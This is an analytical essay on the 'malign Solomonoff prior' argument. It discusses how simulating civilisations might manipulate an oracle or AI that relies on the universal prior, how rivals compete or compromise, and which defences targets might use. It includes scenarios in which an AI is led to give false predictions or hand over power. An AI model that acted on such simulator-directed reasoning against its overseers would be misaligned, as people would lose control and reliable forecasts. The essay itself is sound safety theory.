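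Ignoring small probabilities has its own difficulties. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe someone who trades a guaranteed benefit for one that is slightly less likely but enormously greater, then keeps making trades of the same kind. Each trade looks like an improvement, but the series ends with a tiny chance of something unimaginably good. Anyone who prefers the guaranteed benefit to that chance must either refuse one of the trades, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

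If the agents nevertheless ignore small probabilities, large stakes can no longer make up for a negligible chance of affecting a decision, so they will try to influence only targets with whom they have a serious chance of success. Those might include someone whose universal prior the agents already dominate, or an oracle that is one of a few originals among a great many simulations that offer rewards.

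Agents willing to act on even the smallest chance of success would not necessarily try to influence our universe. They would have many other long shots to choose from, some with even larger or infinite rewards.

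## Rival influencers and targets that refuse

An agent deciding whether to influence another universe also has to consider who else might be trying. Other civilisations may want the target to choose differently, and they may undo the agent's influence. The agent also has to consider the target's own policy, because simulators gain nothing from a decision-maker that ignores them.

### Whether rivals cancel out

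In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that all this influence would have no net effect. Civilisations have different preferences, so about as many should push a given decision one way as the other. They can work this out and will see no point in trying, and if some try anyway, their efforts should still cancel out.

Rivals who cancel each other out can still do the target a lot of harm. Suppose that on ordinary evidence the next bit has a 90 per cent chance of being a 1. One civilisation wants the target to expect a 1, another wants it to expect a 0, and the target gives each one's influence a thousand times the weight of the ordinary explanation. The target's probability for a 1 is then (1,000 + 0.9)/2,001, or about 50 per cent. Neither civilisation gets the prediction it wanted, and the target loses nearly everything it learned from its data.

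It also doesn't follow that the rivals should give up. Suppose now that the ordinary evidence is evenly balanced, that full control of the decision is worth 100 units to each of them, and that an attempt costs 10. If each one's gain is proportional to the target's confidence in the answer it wants, the results are roughly these:

| | B does nothing | B makes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 90 |
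| A makes an attempt | A gets 90, B gets 0 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

The two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by trying to exert influence, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had tried. Foreseeing that their efforts will cancel out would stop them only if each could count on the other to stop too.

Many rivals are unlikely to cancel each other out exactly. Suppose a million civilisations each have the same weight as the ordinary explanation and each picks one of two sides at random, with equal odds. One side will typically outnumber the other by about a thousand. This surplus is only a tenth of a per cent of the total, but it has a thousand times the weight of the ordinary explanation, so it determines which way the target leans.

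The sides may not be random either. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai as saying that the people of Predictoria would be "highly motivated to reason about the distribution" of the simulators' changes, and would not simply assume that these cancel. Wyeth suggests that civilisations like Adversaria might push in a common direction even if they failed to coordinate. In Matolcsi's example, they could all want us to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators value and then serves those values. Civilisations that wanted art and civilisations that wanted paperclips would disagree about most decisions, but both would get something from such an AI.

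Rivals can also live in the same universe. A commenter under Xu's essay predicted that a universe's inhabitants would end up in "an intergalactic war over what string to output". Xu thought this unlikely because weight falls exponentially with complexity and because acausal trade is possible. His answer fits rivals in separate universes better, because those who share a universe can fight, or can negotiate and enforce agreements without acausal trade.

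### Why one rival might prevail

In one of several replies to the cancellation objection, Xu suggests that one simple universe may have most of the influence on any particular version of the prior. If the simplest universe with interested inhabitants takes 100 bits to describe and its nearest rival takes 110, the simplest has 1,024 times the rival's weight. But there could be many rivals at 110 bits, since there are 1,024 times as many strings of that length as of 100 bits. The simplest universe dominates only if the number of interested civilisations grows more slowly with description length than their weights shrink, and nobody knows whether it does.

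Xu also expects civilisations with different values to care about different decisions, so that few would be both simple enough and interested enough to compete over any one decision. This is plausible for minor decisions but less so for one that shapes the whole future of a universe. Such a decision affects how much happiness, suffering, art and iron the universe will contain, so nearly everyone who cares about the universe will have a preference.

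Finally, Xu supposes that 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences are interested in every decision. Each could act with 1 per cent probability, which he says would give it a hundredth of the resources in expectation. If the resources are vast enough, that share may still be worthwhile.

The figure is a little too high if each universe draws its own lot. There is a 37 per cent chance that exactly one acts, a 37 per cent chance that none does, and a 26 per cent chance that several do. If those who act together split the prize, each universe can expect about 0.63 per cent of it. Each could expect the full 1 per cent if they all used a single lot, such as digits of pi that pick one universe from a numbered list. But they would all have to arrive separately at the same list and the same digits.

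The lottery's main attraction is that it saves resources. Suppose that control of the decision is worth 1,000 units to the agents in any of the universes and that an attempt to gain it uses 50.

| Policy | Average gain | Average cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 always act | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Each acts with a probability of 1% | 6.3 | 0.5 | +5.8 |
| One always acts while the others keep to 1% | 634 for that one | 50 | +584 |

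The last row shows how tempting it is to cheat. Xu says civilisations in different universes would not defect against each other, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. A civilisation that reasons like the other 99 can't expect to be the only one that cheats. Strict causal decision theorists are unlikely to be a problem, since they would not take part. A civilisation is more likely to cheat if it thinks its decision is linked to the target's but not to its rivals'.

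### Why a small number of attempts may not be stable

Christiano's critic in the 2018 exchange also expected competition to leave each civilisation with very little influence. Christiano replied that this could not show that the universal prior is safe. When hardly anyone is manipulating it, a newcomer can gain a lot, so more will join, and by the time joining is no longer worthwhile, the prior is already heavily manipulated. He agreed that competition limits total manipulation, but thought the manipulators would hold a large majority of the probability before reaching that limit.

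The 100 universes illustrate his reasoning. If each considers only its own advantage and treats the others' choices as fixed, a 1 per cent chance of acting is not stable, because each would gain by acting more often. That incentive disappears when the probability reaches about 20 per cent. About 20 universes then act, and each can expect a twentieth of the prize, which equals the 50 units an attempt takes. On average the universes gain nothing by acting, but the target is almost certain to face manipulation.

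The extent of the manipulation depends on how much the first attempt gains relative to the resources it uses. Suppose each civilisation has a hundredth of the weight of the ordinary explanation, its gain is proportional to its share of the target's confidence, and civilisations keep joining until the last one gains only just enough to make up for the resources it spends.

| Value of full control, as a multiple of the cost | Civilisations that join | Their combined share of the target's confidence |
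|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

Christiano's conclusion holds in the last two rows. In the top row, an attempt isn't worth making even without competition, so nobody starts. He shows only that rivalry alone will not keep the prior free of influence. His conclusion also requires enough civilisations that are able to join. If only 50 existed, their combined share could never exceed a third. And since they cannot see each other join, each has to predict how many others will, and they may all be wrong.

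### What an agreement would require

Competition of this kind is wasteful. In the example with 100 universes, the competitors use 1,000 units between them to win a prize worth 1,000, when one of them could have acted for all using 50. Christiano expects them to notice this. In a story he told in 2021, in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the inhabitants may find that they are competing mainly with civilisations like their own. He thinks it reasonably likely that they would then strike bargains early in their history and use only enough resources to make sure that such civilisations together dominate the prior. In 2018 he had said that he expected the competitors to use their influence to promote compromise values, though he recognised that few people shared his confidence in acausal coordination.

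An agreement would save the influencers resources, but they would all push the same way and the target would get no relief. The agreement might still not be a disaster for the target. Xu discusses a desperate humanity that uses the prior to choose the values that will control its whole future. He says that if such bargains are possible, the result might contain some fraction of human values.

Isolated civilisations cannot negotiate, so each has to work out the terms of a compromise alone. Oesterheld argues that civilisations whose decisions are correlated should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with weights that give each participant the same gain from the compromise. Suppose one civilisation values happiness, another values art, and the target can choose between three futures.

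| Future | Value to the first civilisation | Value to the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All happiness | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All art | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A mixture | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Both should push for the mixture, which gives each of them 80 units, when a fight would give each about 50, minus the resources used in fighting. But the two civilisations' preferences don't determine how many units of art are worth one of happiness. If the figures for happiness were ten times as large, the sums would be 1,000, 100 and 880, and the best future would be the one with no art. Oesterheld acknowledges that it is hard to compare utilities between agents, and offers a method for choosing the weights, but the civilisations would need to settle on the same method without consulting each other. If no mixture were worth more than 50 to each, an agreement would save them only the resources they would have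 used in competing.

They would also have to know who the other participants are and what they want. Wyeth doubts this is easy, because influencers who cannot compute the universal prior may be unable to reason about each other well enough to coordinate. A civilisation could still estimate which values are common among advanced civilisations without examining any particular one, and that estimate might be enough for a rough compromise.

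Rough estimates, however, leave room for self-serving ones. A civilisation might commit early to demanding 80 per cent of the benefit, believing that others would settle for the rest. If a rival did the same, their demands would total 160 per cent, and neither would find out in time to back down.

A civilisation that knew it had a thousand times the weight of all its rivals combined would also have little reason to share. So Xu's suggestion that one universe dominates and the idea that rivals have to compromise can't both be true of the same decision. Uncertainty about who will dominate may be a further reason to bargain early. A civilisation that hasn't yet worked out how simple its universe is doesn't know whether it will be strong or weak, and can accept an equal division as insurance.

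### Targets that refuse to respond

A target might avoid manipulation by ignoring it. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant argued that simulators will copy a target only if they expect this to change what it does. If the target would act the same way with or without copies, they have no reason to run any, so it can conclude that it isn't in one of their simulations. Similarly, blackmailers have no reason to threaten someone they know will never pay. The participant suspected that malign priors were more a problem of decision theory than of belief, and that causal and evidential decision theorists were the most vulnerable to it.

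Another participant answered that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose anything. It does not experience a malign hypothesis as an attack, because the hypothesis is part of what it believes about the world. Its model of the world might suddenly predict, with no reference to simulators, that nearly every available action will be disastrous. The agent can't decide to act independently of its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to harm it, since that is also a belief.

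The disagreement is partly about different kinds of target. An agent that reasons explicitly about simulators can identify the step at which it would give in and adopt a policy of not taking it, but an agent that relies on predictions it can't inspect has no such step to refuse. Matolcsi's oracle does reason explicitly, but it cares only about predicting correctly, so to ignore the simulators it would have to give an answer it believed to be false. Refusal is possible only for a target that cares about the consequences of its answers, or for the people who decide whether to rely on the target.

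For refusal to deter the simulators, they must also be able to foresee it. If they can't tell which one of a thousand similar decision-makers would refuse, they will copy that one along with the rest.

A target can also learn from refusing. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that a target learns something when a promised reward doesn't arrive, but that threats may stay credible for longer because simulators need to carry them out only if the target disobeys. A target that always obeyed would never discover that a threat was empty, but if it refused something minor and came to no harm, it would have some reason to take the next threat less seriously. This is little help if the first demand is irreversible. As the reply noted, the simulators might ask the target to hand over all its power and then wait for the reward.

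### Weighing answers by what depends on them

A target can also accept that it is probably in a simulation but act as if it were not. In the comments on Xu's essay, Christiano said that ruling out malign hypotheses, if it was possible at all, would probably take a decision-theoretic approach. The target would choose by expected utility and use the prior only to work out how its decision was linked to the things it valued. Simulators might then best explain its experiences without accounting for most of what it cared about.

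Matolcsi proposes a remedy of this kind in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*. In base reality, large parts of a universe depend on where the humans' border with the aliens runs. In a simulation that takes little compute, the humans control only the few resources the simulators allow them. People who care about how much good they do should therefore weigh each possibility by both its probability and how much depends on their decision in it.

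Suppose a decision has a million simulated copies for every real one, with a billion units at stake in the real decision and one unit in each copy. The target has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being in base reality. But if every version of it chooses what is best for base reality, they gain a billion units there and lose at most a million in the simulations. They should therefore make that choice, even though each is almost certain that it is simulated.

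We can apply the same weights to the oracle's forecasts, which on ordinary evidence were 90 per cent for approval after a war and 30 per cent after a concession. Weighting each forecast in proportion to what depends on it gives the following results.

| Rewarding simulations per real decision | Weight of base reality | Approval after war | Approval after concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9% | 89.9% | 30.1% |
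| 600 million | 62.5% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With the weights, changing the advice takes more than 600 million simulations for every real oracle, whereas three for every five other oracles were enough without them.

The simulators could respond by running more copies or by offering larger rewards. With a million copies, they would have to offer each one more than 1,000 units, so that the total, by the target's own standards, exceeds the billion units it would lose in base reality. They could no longer win an enormous concession by running a few simulations that take few resources.

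Matolcsi mentions that a civilisation with a huge universe could run very large simulations, or reward the simulated people in the outer universe, so that more depended on a simulated decision than on a real one in a small universe. He doesn't think this changes much, because deciding correctly in the huge universe itself matters even more, and base realities are much bigger in total than simulated ones. That is a good answer if people in huge universes face similar decisions and tend to choose as the target does, but it is less useful to a target in a small universe whose problem arises nowhere else.

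Matolcsi reasons about his own life in the same way. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation and will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes writing. But he would not bet a friend $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if the simulation were about to end and valuable if he were in base reality.

The remedy works less well for a selfish target, and Matolcsi admits that he has no really good answer for this case. Torture would be as bad for Dup as for Dr. Evil, so by Dr. Evil's values the decision matters no more in base reality than in the laboratory.

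It can also fail if the target gives more weight to simple universes. Suppose the simulators' universe takes 30 fewer bits to describe than the target's, and the target weights the two accordingly. Each copy then counts about a billion times as much as before, and the million copies together outweigh the real decision by about a million to one. A commenter under Wyeth's post calls this a scam, in which agents from a slightly simpler universe persuade the target to trade its entire universe for a small share of theirs. But the trade is a good one for the target if its weights are right.

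Finally, the target has to know what it values before it can judge how much depends on a decision. An AI that was still learning its values by observing people would be vulnerable, because simulators could show it simulated people who wanted something else. Its designers might tell it to disregard every hypothesis in which it is being simulated, but it is unclear how they could define those hypotheses precisely enough.

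### Hiding the prior or not using it

Xu considers two further defences for people who use the universal prior. They could let precise details of their history determine which programming language defines it. The agents would then have to simulate that history exactly to learn the language, which might take too much computation. Agents who didn't know the language couldn't concentrate on the targets whose language suited them, so they would lose much of the anthropic update. People could also choose the language at random. If they chose among a million languages with equal probability, a civilisation whose universe was simple in only one of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of influence.

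As Xu points out, this assumes that exact histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. The defence also adds little against agents who want to influence the exact prior, because they will probably have already simulated the target's history to match its data. It would be more effective against agents who use only a rough simulation. In using this defence, the target may also pick a language in which the true laws of physics take many more bits to describe, and it will then make more mistakes while it learns them.

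The defence also assumes that the agents cannot coordinate. A million civilisations, each suited to a different language, might agree to push for the same compromise, so that the target got the same misleading prediction whichever language it picked. But each would still have to make its own attempt, and nearly all the attempts would be wasted.

The other defence is not to use the prior for decisions. Xu argues that how humans reason is evidence of how agents elsewhere reason. If we conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to rely on it, they may do the same. If nobody uses it, nobody has a reason to spend resources influencing it. Xu notes that this symmetry fails if some civilisations don't see the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. For example, people in a universe with enormous computing power might be able to base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone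 thought of it.

Christiano's point about stability applies here too. If nobody is manipulating the prior, it is a safe and extremely good predictor, so any civilisation able to approximate it has a reason to start using it. Once enough of them do, influencing them becomes worthwhile. Universal avoidance can last only if civilisations avoid the prior even when they believe nobody is manipulating it.

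A few civilisations that carelessly use the prior needn't endanger those that refuse to, because agents who choose their targets will concentrate on the ones that use it. But refusing gives no protection if simulators rely on the number of copies they run, as they do in the version of the argument with Matolcsi's oracle.
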